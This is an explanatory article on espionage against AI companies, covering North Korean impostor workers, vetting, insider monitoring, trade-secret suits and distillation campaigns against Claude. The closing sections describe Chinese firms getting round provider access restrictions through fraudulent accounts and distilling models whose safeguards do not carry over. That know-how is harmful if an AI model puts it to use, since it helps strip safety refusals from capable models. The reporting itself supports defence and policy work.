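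Some approaches now begin with a fake of a familiar voice. Michael Evanoff, a former head of diplomatic security at the State Department, says in *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) that a few seconds of public audio are enough to clone an executive's voice, and that in controlled settings people correctly identify live video fakes only about half the time. An engineer might refuse to describe a project to a stranger at a bar but explain it to someone who looks and sounds like the head of research. The company can prevent this by requiring staff to call back on a known number before discussing anything secret. Evanoff is now chief security officer of Verkada, which sells security equipment, so he has an interest in companies taking such threats seriously.

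### Why an executive is hard to warn

Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative, lists four warning signs, all of which help a spy. A fast-moving relationship leaves the target less time to check the other person's story or ask a friend's opinion. Persistent questions reveal what the target knows and will talk about. An introduction from the boss makes influential colleagues less cautious than they would be with a stranger. Secrecy keeps away anyone who might object, and later it gives the target something to hide.

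All four signs are also common in an executive's ordinary life. Customers ask about future products and want to meet the head of sales. People having an affair hide it from their families. Alice Huang was both a customer's representative and, by most accounts, Huang's lover, so almost anything she asked him could have had an innocent explanation. O'Neill told Ma that the signs are harder to recognise in someone the executive already trusts.

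An approach to an executive is harder to detect and harder to challenge. A junior engineer who asks about other people's projects will attract attention, but a chief executive is entitled to know nearly everything, so his computer activity rarely looks suspicious. His assistants and bodyguards may notice a new companion long before the security department does, but they have good reason to be discreet. Whoever raises the subject has to tell a powerful person, usually without proof, that he has misjudged a friend or lover. If the warning came from an intelligence agency, the person delivering it may not be allowed to explain the evidence.

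Success can also make an executive less cautious. Huang told the Senate that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics "clearly enough". An executive who has judged customers and partners well for three decades may reasonably trust his instincts, but intelligence officers are trained to seem trustworthy.

Bodyguards do little to stop these approaches, because they have no authority to turn away an executive's dinner guests. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million protecting Huang in fiscal 2026, and about 38 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index paid for security for at least some executives in 2025, up from 28 per cent in 2023, Tuddenham reports.

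O'Neill recommends teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. The second suggestion is more important, because someone in love may remember the training and think it doesn't apply. A company could, for example, agree in advance that the security chief will tell a named independent director about any concern over an executive's relationship. The director can then ask the executive to stop handling business that involves the other person while someone checks the facts. An innocent friend loses little by this, and the executive is more likely to accept a rule he agreed to before they met.

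### The companies' advice to staff

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave their staff advice about spies in 2026, according to the New York Times report that IANS summarises. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies also discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. The table lists these measures alongside two that Evanoff recommends for executives.

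| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strangers at industry events | A casual first meeting | Introductions through colleagues or customers | Staff miss people they went there to meet |
| Not drinking alone in hotel bars | Approaches to tired or drunk travellers | Gyms, dating apps, approaches at home | Small |
| Not sending single men abroad (discussed only) | Romantic approaches to those men at foreign conferences | Approaches to everyone else, and to the same men at home | Lost opportunities and probable discrimination |
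| Taking loaner laptops and phones | Copying of stored files and messages | Anything the traveller says aloud | Inconvenience |
| Varying daily routines | Staged chance meetings and physical attacks | People the executive already knows | Inconvenience |

None of the advice to staff would have stopped the woman at the gym from starting a conversation, or kept Alice Huang away from Huang, since she worked for a customer. The advice is still useful because an officer who meets fewer people at a conference has fewer candidates to choose from, and avoiding the hotel bar is easy. But the advice mainly prevents first meetings, and most of the harm comes from what happens over the following months.

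Keeping single men at home is the weakest of these measures, because they aren't necessarily the easiest targets. A married employee who has an affair has more to hide, and an intelligence officer can threaten to expose him. Huang was married. Foreign services can also approach women, and many approaches involve money, flattery or friendship instead of sex. The rule would also be legally risky. Federal law bars employers from denying people work opportunities because of their sex, and California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have their headquarters, also bars discrimination by marital status.

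Advice that encourages staff to suspect people can also produce many false reports, because nearly all new acquaintances are innocent. Suppose a company's employees make 10,000 new acquaintances, ten of whom work for a foreign service. Suppose O'Neill's warning signs appear in nine of those ten cases and in five per cent of the others. Staff who reported every acquaintance who showed the signs would report nine spies and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than one report in fifty would be correct. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever spies are rare and the signs are common in ordinary life.

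That rate is reasonable if a report leads only to a quiet check of whether the contact's employer exists, but terrible if the company responds by cutting off the employee's access or telling him to end the relationship. The burden would also fall unevenly. A researcher with family in China or the Gulf will meet more people whom a nervous colleague finds suspicious, and may learn to avoid old friends or stop mentioning them.

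Such caution would help a foreign service. An employee who expects trouble for dating a foreigner has a reason to hide the relationship, and the person he is dating, if she is a spy, can use the secret against him. Google's engineer instead told the security team while he had nothing to be ashamed of. Companies can encourage such reports by promising that nobody will suffer for reporting a contact, even a late or embarrassing one, and by telling the employee what they found when they checked the contact. They can also make clear that an employee can go on seeing almost anyone he likes, provided he doesn't discuss unreleased work and speaks up if someone keeps asking about it.

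## How are applicants and staff screened, and how well does it work?

A foreign intelligence service can try to get its own person hired instead of befriending an employee. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of false applicants and pressure on existing staff. In the sentence about applicants that Constantin quotes, the company doesn't name a country or say whether any of them were hired.

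The two warnings call for different defences. Vetting checks a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties, and can expose an impostor before the company sends out a laptop. It is of little use when someone threatens an honest employee three years later. Companies then rely on insider-risk monitoring, which means watching how staff use systems and buildings for signs that someone is taking or leaking secrets.

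### North Korean remote workers

The best-documented false applicants are North Korean programmers who work remotely under other people's names. There are thousands of them, according to the FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), and their government takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of what they earn. It spends part of the money on nuclear weapons.

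A team of these workers can steal an identity or pay an American for the use of a real name and a networking account with years of history. Freelancers in South Asia or West Africa may then send out the applications and do the interviews. When a company makes an offer, it mails a laptop to what appears to be the new employee's home. A paid helper there keeps the laptop online so that the worker can control it from abroad while the company sees an ordinary American internet connection. This arrangement is known as a laptop farm. The teams also ask helpers to appear on camera, give fingerprints and take drug tests.

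Most of these workers want a salary, but they also take secrets. The FBI says they "almost always" copy data, because most of them have to record their screens to show their managers their daily work. A recording made at an AI company could include source code and research results, even if nobody in North Korea had asked for them.

On 13 October the Department of Justice announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, the seizure of about 187 devices, and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas (*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker*, 2026). That is fewer than five devices per address, which is consistent with the FBI's observation that the teams now spread their laptops over more homes. Prosecutors say the two arrested Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between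 2019 and 2026 (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, 2026). The average is about $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. The charges are still allegations.

In another case, John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old defence contractor with a top secret clearance, has pleaded guilty. He let others apply for jobs in his name, according to Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*. They sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers. A Californian company hired "Kurrle" as a software engineer for a generative AI project for the US military, sent a laptop to his house and paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of induction. On a video call to check the new employee's right to work, staff noticed that the man on screen didn't match Kurrle's age or appearance. The company dismissed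 him before he did any work on the military contract. Kurrle accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea, but says he didn't know of the connection at the time.

The best evidence about AI companies comes from Okta, which sells software for checking identities. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, by Okta researchers Conant and Tilley (2025), links more than 130 identities used by North Korean applicants to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. Interviews at organisations working on AI rose markedly from mid-2023. Conant and Tilley think the applicants were following the boom in AI jobs rather than hunting for AI secrets, and estimate that at most a tenth reached a follow-up interview. They name no AI company. They also keep part of their method secret to avoid alerting the North Koreans, so outsiders can't check how they decided who was North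 Korean.

Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, says North Korean IT workers want AI jobs both for the salaries and for the valuable data that such employees can reach (Kell, 2025, *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*). The motive may not matter much to an AI company, since someone who applied for the money can still pass on what he finds.

Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns, according to Endorsed, a start-up that sells screening (Gerut, 2026). This is the most alarming figure but also the weakest, because matching a pattern doesn't identify the applicant. Conant and Tilley point out that North Korean workers look a lot like ordinary people who secretly hold several remote jobs at once.

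### Vetting, step by step

Vetting normally starts with identity. Federal law requires new employees to prove their identity and their right to work in the United States with documents, and employers can check the details against government records through the online service E-Verify. A stolen identity will often pass, because the name, birth date and Social Security number belong to a real person. Comparing the face on the screen with the document is more useful, and is how the Californian company caught its impostor. Amazon repeats the identity check at several stages and now holds more interviews in person.

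The employer, or a screening firm it pays, then contacts former employers and universities. Schmidt said some false applicants list companies that are properly registered and have someone to "verify" the job, but do no business. A careful checker will therefore look for other evidence of the company's business, such as customers or former colleagues. Amazon's AI model searches applications for inconsistent locations and for links to nearly 200 institutions the company considers high-risk, and people then check the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*. Amazon also looks for a plus sign before the phone number, which most Americans leave out but many honest immigrants include.

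A financial check looks for debts that might make someone easier to bribe. The employer needs the applicant's written permission to get a credit report, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. California bans such reports for most jobs but makes an exception for those with access to trade secrets, which would include many jobs at an AI company. A credit report doesn't show foreign bank accounts or fees from a consultancy secretly working for an intelligence service.

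Foreign ties are the hardest thing to screen for. A company can ask about outside jobs, directorships and research funding, and compare the answers with company registers, published papers and sanctions lists. It also needs to repeat these checks after hiring, because an employee like Ding, the Google engineer, may start a business abroad years later. Questions about where someone was born or where their parents live are legally much riskier.

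Government investigators can see far more than companies can. An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, travel and debts, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators interview neighbours and former colleagues and check names against FBI and intelligence files. Some agencies add a polygraph test, which a 1988 law bars most private employers from using. After granting the clearance, the government runs automated checks for new arrests and debts. A company has no access to intelligence files, so it may find nothing wrong with an applicant whom the CIA has watched meeting a foreign officer, unless the government decides to help. A company also can't get clearances for all its staff, because the government grants them only for work that involves classified information.

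A security clearance does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy either. Kurrle had one, and his co-conspirators used it to apply for sensitive work. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time.

### How monitoring works

Insider-risk monitoring begins with records that computers and doors already produce. They show which files a person opened, copied, printed or uploaded, which code they downloaded, where and when they logged in, and which doors they tried. Software on a work laptop can add detail. HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025) reports that Amazon first noticed one impostor through a slight delay in a laptop's keystroke data. Such a delay can mean that someone is controlling the laptop remotely.

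The FBI lists other signs of this kind: remote-control programs, small devices that let someone operate a computer from a distance, software unrelated to the person's job, and bank accounts or addresses that change unusually often. It stresses that none is reliable alone. Company IT departments, for example, use the same remote-control programs to fix people's laptops. Amazon also monitors the quality of people's work, and Schmidt said impostors write markedly worse code in the office than remotely, presumably because nobody is there to help them.

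The simplest way to score unusual behaviour is to compare a person with their own past and with colleagues in similar jobs. For example, an engineer might open an average of 40 internal documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 15. If she opens 115 one day, the software calculates that she is (115 − 40) / 15 = 5 standard deviations above her average. It scores uploads, working hours and other signals in the same way, then weights the scores and adds them up. An upload to a private account would normally count for more than a late night, and the software may increase the whole score if she has just resigned. The software sends an alert if the total passes a threshold.

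Monitoring that looks for departures from an employee's usual pattern can miss a patient thief who copies a few files a day from his first week. Comparing him with his colleagues helps only if they don't handle similar files. The method also raises false alarms when people's work changes. A researcher who moves to a new project will open many unfamiliar documents at once, and so will everyone on a team before a product launch.

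An analyst therefore has to look for an innocent explanation before anyone approaches the employee. The analyst can often find one by checking project records or asking a manager a neutral question. If the analyst finds none, a sensible procedure requires someone from the legal or personnel department to approve a closer look, so that a single analyst can't read a colleague's messages on a hunch. Investigators examine the contents of files or interview the person only after that approval.

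### Why most people flagged are innocent

A hypothetical company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are spies. Its monitoring flags 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags four spies and about 50 other people, so only about 7 per cent of those flagged are spies.

Spies are so rare that screening produces more false alarms than real finds, as do reports of suspicious acquaintances. This is called the base-rate problem. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

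| Change | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Monitoring catches every spy | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| There is only one spy | 0.8 on average | 50 | 2% |
| Everyone flagged goes through a second, independent check of equal accuracy | 3.2 on average | 0.5 on average | 86% |

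Cutting false alarms changes the result far more than catching the last spy does. The second check looks like the best option, but only if it is independent of the first. If the first alert came from a large download and the second check is for late-night logins, a researcher rushing to finish a project may fail both for the same reason. Asking her manager what she was working on is more independent, because the answer doesn't come from the same logs.

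The calculation also covers only one round of monitoring. If the company scored everyone once a month, and each month's errors were unrelated to the last, it would flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, because some jobs are always unusual.

At this level of accuracy, an alert therefore justifies only a quiet check. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence of innocence, since the fifth spy went undetected.

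### How well detection does in tests

Researchers rarely have enough real spies to test a detector on, so they plant or simulate cases. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested a system on records of about 5,500 computer users at a real company, into which a separate team had inserted invented cases of malicious behaviour. The system ranked each user's activity on each day by how suspicious it looked, and planted cases were up to 65 times as common among the top 50 entries as in the data as a whole. But if one entry in a thousand was malicious, even that top 50 would contain only about three planted cases and 47 false alarms.

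Tuor and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), tested models on data from a simulated organisation of 4,000 people. Their best model scored malicious activity higher, on average, than about 95.5 per cent of other activity. If it scored all 4,000 people on a given day, an analyst working down from the highest score would have to check about 180 people, on average, to reach a given spy.

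Both projects are old, and current AI models could do much of the analyst's reading, such as checking whether a download fits someone's assigned work. That should reduce the false alarms that reach a person. But a real spy may know what the company monitors and behave differently from a simulated one, which acts as its designers imagine.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found the same trade-off in their 2003 review of the polygraph. They imagined giving a fairly accurate test to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass.

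Amazon says that in its own hiring it has blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that attempts rose by an average of 27 per cent a quarter in 2025. It found one who had got through, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*. These figures don't give a detection rate, because Amazon can't count the impostors it has missed. It also may not know how many of the applicants it rejected were honest, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and have little chance to correct a mistake. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives" that harm legitimate employees and filter out qualified applicants.

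### National origin and citizenship

American law limits whom a company may single out. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from treating people worse because of their race or national origin. An immigration law bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. An AI company therefore can't reject applicants because they were born in China, or give only Chinese-American engineers an extra interview with the security team. But it can ask everyone who applies for a sensitive job whether they have a second employer or foreign funding, and act on the answers.

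An employer may still hire only citizens if a law or government contract requires it, and may turn down someone who can't get a clearance that the job legally requires. Export rules also complicate hiring, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, and may need a licence.

Following official security advice can get an employer into legal trouble. The FBI suggests that companies require a US passport to make it harder for impostors to get hired. But new employees can generally choose which approved documents to show to prove their right to work, and permanent residents who aren't citizens don't have US passports. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had unnecessarily demanded foreign passports from permanent residents while checking its compliance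 with export rules. Comparing everyone's face with whichever document they present is safer.

Some people in security think these laws ignore the obvious fact that Chinese intelligence often approaches people of Chinese descent and can threaten their relatives in China. In the base-rate example, suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff were born in China, including three of the five spies, and the company monitored only that group. It would flag an average of 2.4 spies and ten innocent people, so about 19 per cent of those flagged would be spies instead of 7 per cent. But it would catch fewer spies, since it could never find the other two, and all the false suspicion would fall on one group. A foreign service that noticed the policy could also recruit people outside that group. Kurrle was an American with a clearance, and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI is Saudi.

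### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. Prosecutors also used it to charge university researchers with hiding Chinese affiliations from the agencies that funded them, often without alleging that they had stolen anything. The jury in the trial of one researcher, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, couldn't agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

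In 2021, journalists Guo, Aloe and Hao analysed the cases for MIT Technology Review and counted 148 people charged, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. That figure doesn't prove bias, because a programme focused on the Chinese government will involve many people with ties to China. The collapsed cases are better evidence that prosecutors treated such ties as more suspicious than they were.

The initiative also led to convictions for real espionage. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, received a 20-year prison sentence for trying to get jet engine secrets from GE Aviation. A Chinese-born GE engineer whom Xu had cultivated helped the FBI catch him. If GE had kept Chinese-born engineers away from sensitive work, or made them afraid to report a contact, the FBI might have lost its best source.

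The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's national security division, said genuine security concerns had driven the cases. But he said grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and employees of AI companies don't depend on federal grants, so the figures can't be applied directly to those companies. But the companies have a lot to lose if their own staff come to feel the same way. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, people with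 first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American ones. If a security policy drove some of them to work in China, China would gain their knowledge without any espionage.

### Staff privacy

An American employer can generally monitor work laptops and accounts if it has told staff. California gives employees more protection than most states do. Its constitutional right to privacy applies to private companies, and since 2023 staff of large businesses have been able to ask what personal data their employer holds. State law also stops employers from demanding access to private social media accounts, except when investigating misconduct.

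Personal phones are a harder case because people use them for both work and private life. OpenAI's security team reportedly examined the personal phones of three researchers the company dismissed in October 2026. Employees can refuse such a search, but they have little choice if they expect to lose a well-paid job for refusing.

The American Prospect objects to another part of Anthropic's security work, which it calls "pre-crime policing". It quotes a security programme manager at the company who spoke on a podcast about moving towards "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". The criticism is mostly about how Anthropic watches outsiders, including protesters. But prediction raises the same problem for employees, who can disprove an accusation about a particular file much more easily than a forecast that they may one day become a risk.

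Security staff can reply that a company which only investigates completed thefts will usually act too late. This is a good argument for logging access to model weights but a much weaker one for collecting details of employees' debts, relationships and families, because those files are themselves worth stealing. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. An intelligence service could use such records to choose targets. A company can reduce the danger by collecting less, deleting the results of checks that found nothing, and keeping investigators' files away from managers who decide on pay and promotion.

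### Leaks and whistleblowers

An employee who copies documents for a regulator may leave the same logs as one who copies them for a foreign service. A team that looks for leaks can therefore catch whistleblowers, and it can discourage them from reporting even if it catches no one. It is hard to measure how many reports this prevents, because there is no record of the reports employees decide not to make.

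Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had warned its board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He has said the company's stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Even if that is right, colleagues who heard only that someone had complained and then lost his job might keep quiet, including about security failures that a counterintelligence team would want to know about.

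The law protects some disclosures. A 2016 federal law lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, without liability under trade-secret law. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law gives general permission to talk to journalists or outside researchers, who are often best able to judge a technical concern.

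Companies can't excuse everyone who claims to be a whistleblower, because a spy could make the same claim. But investigators can check where the documents went. If an employee sent them only to a regulator or her lawyer, the company should normally close the leak inquiry and look into her complaint. It can also require someone outside the security department to approve any search involving an employee who has recently raised a concern, so that executives can't use a spy hunt to find out who complained about them.

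## How do rival companies get at each other's secrets?

A company can learn a rival's methods by hiring the people who developed them, even if the rival vets every applicant and monitors its staff. It can also use the rival's model like any other customer and train its own model on the answers. Neither method requires an intelligence service, and the law gives AI companies only limited protection against either.

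### What a departing engineer may take with her

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over much the same conduct that the criminal law punishes. The company has to show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used one of its trade secrets by improper means.

An engineer who has spent two years training models can take to her next job her understanding of published methods, her speed at finding faults and her sense of which experiments are worth running. She can't take a copy of the source code or tell her new colleagues the exact mixture of data her old employer chose after months of tests. Some knowledge is harder to classify. If confidential experiments showed her that a method fails, she can't forget the result and will steer her new team away from the method, perhaps without saying why.

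In some American states, an employer can argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use what she knows. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California rejects this argument. A state court reasoned in 2002 that accepting the argument would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for a competitor, which California doesn't allow. A company there also isn't liable merely for possessing a rival's secret. Anyone suing a competitor has to show what the competitor did, as well as what the employee did before she joined it.

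### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. (xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July, KQED reports.) Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access to all of xAI's technology. According to the complaint, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, he uploaded confidential files to his personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says the files included its entire source code.

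Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI says that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to hide the theft. If xAI is describing the admission accurately, it is strong evidence that he took the files, but not that he gave them to anyone.

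The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and took phones, computers and a flash drive. Prosecutors have told him he is the subject of a criminal investigation. On 2 September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed he no longer had its confidential information. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue an order, so it is weaker evidence against him than it looks. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Li has since invoked his right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI.

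### The suit against OpenAI

xAI also sued OpenAI, which had hired or made offers to eight of its employees at around the same time. The complaint accused a second engineer of copying source code to his own device, and a finance executive of taking plans for new data centres. OpenAI answered that Li never worked for it and that the second engineer had deleted his files before he joined.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. xAI had alleged that several employees talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal and downloaded files while negotiating their new jobs. But it hadn't alleged that OpenAI received the files or asked for them. Lin wrote that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg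 Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

The restraining order xAI won against Li had made this part of its case harder. Li never started at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that he had used its code there.

Lin let xAI rewrite its complaint, and the new version centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. His slides allegedly compared ways of training Grok 4 and described problems xAI had found. xAI argued that OpenAI's engineers, who worked on the same kind of training, must have recognised the material as secret, especially as the first slide was labelled "confidential material".

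Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI asked Li for anything secret. xAI hadn't said how detailed the slides were, or even that Li had displayed them. Interviewers who saw the label might have thought it referred to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment quiet. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a technical report with the owner's name and a confidentiality warning on the cover.

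She also held that OpenAI would not be liable even if its engineers had recognised a secret, as long as they only listened. The Act covers acquiring a secret, and in her reading a company acquires something only by taking active steps to get it. Under that reading, a company could ask several people from the same rival for technical talks and learn a great deal, provided it didn't ask for secrets or use any that it knew a candidate had no right to share.

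The dismissal doesn't settle whether Li told OpenAI anything secret. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI gave notice of an appeal in July 2026, and that hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal expenses. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk, who had lost another case against the company in May. To recover its costs, OpenAI has to show that xAI sued in bad faith. Losing twice is not enough to prove that, and in 2019 the federal appeals court for California reversed an award of costs because nobody had shown an improper motive. Apple filed a trade-secret suit against OpenAI a few days before OpenAI's request.

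If the appeals court revives xAI's case, the company may also have to show that OpenAI used what its former staff took. In an ordinary case the signs are often visible, as when a salesman leaves with a customer list and his new employer starts ringing the customers. But nobody can look at a model's weights and see which engineer's idea improved them. Beck Reed Riden suggest that plaintiffs look for suspicious speed, as the self-driving company WeRide did in 2019. A rival founded by its former staff demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left. An expert said that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the judge granted an injunction. That argument would be harder to make against OpenAI, which already had leading models and improves them every few months.

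### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation leaves its evidence with the victim, because every request passes through the victim's own servers. The method itself is ordinary. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, with the large model as the "teacher" and the small one as the "student". It has four steps:

1. The student's developers collect prompts in an area they want to improve, such as thousands of programming problems.
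2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, with any reasoning it shows.
3. They discard bad answers. With programming problems, they can run the code and see whether it works.
4. They train the student to reproduce the answers they have kept.

In the last step, the student receives a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software calculates an error, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher used. The error is 2.3 if *p* is 0.1, and 0.22 if *p* is 0.8. The software adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise *p* and so reduce the error, and repeats this for every word of every answer.

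The developers can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts at problems. The software then adjusts the student so that it produces more of the answers that scored well.

In distillation, the student model learns only from text. It has its own weights, often fewer than the teacher's and arranged differently, and it doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training data or source code. It also doesn't gain any ability that the prompts didn't bring out of the teacher. The White House acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that copies made this way lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation needs only a customer's access, although the newspaper also describes the foreign companies as breaking into American networks.

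The student can still gain valuable abilities. If the answers include reasoning, it learns a way of working through problems that may help with subjects the prompts didn't cover. Anthropic says its own research found such gains even in dangerous areas of biology and hacking. It also says its safeguards don't carry over, so the student may have the ability without the teacher's refusals. The distiller still needs a reasonably good student, engineers and a lot of computing power.

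### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

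| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
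| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure | |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor guide to who was most active. Alibaba's total is twelve times DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, about half of Alibaba's daily average.

The number of exchanges a company had with Claude may also differ from the number it used for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed its answers off as their models' work. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the totals may include others they never used. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, and a count of SenseTime's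 own requests would not include those.

The forwarding also exposed secrets to Anthropic, because people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their material to the American company. According to Anthropic, one of them was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and submitted surveillance data about a single person. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency, and his requests contained working passwords for a government database.

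Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies based on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic says it traced them to individual researchers. It matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

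OpenAI has made similar accusations, though with fewer public details. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

A joint advisory in September from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, supports much of this. It names five of the companies on Anthropic's list, plus StepFun. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and point out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained this way. They say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes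 this from government direction.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian is right that distillation is common, but his reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the more specific part of the accusation.

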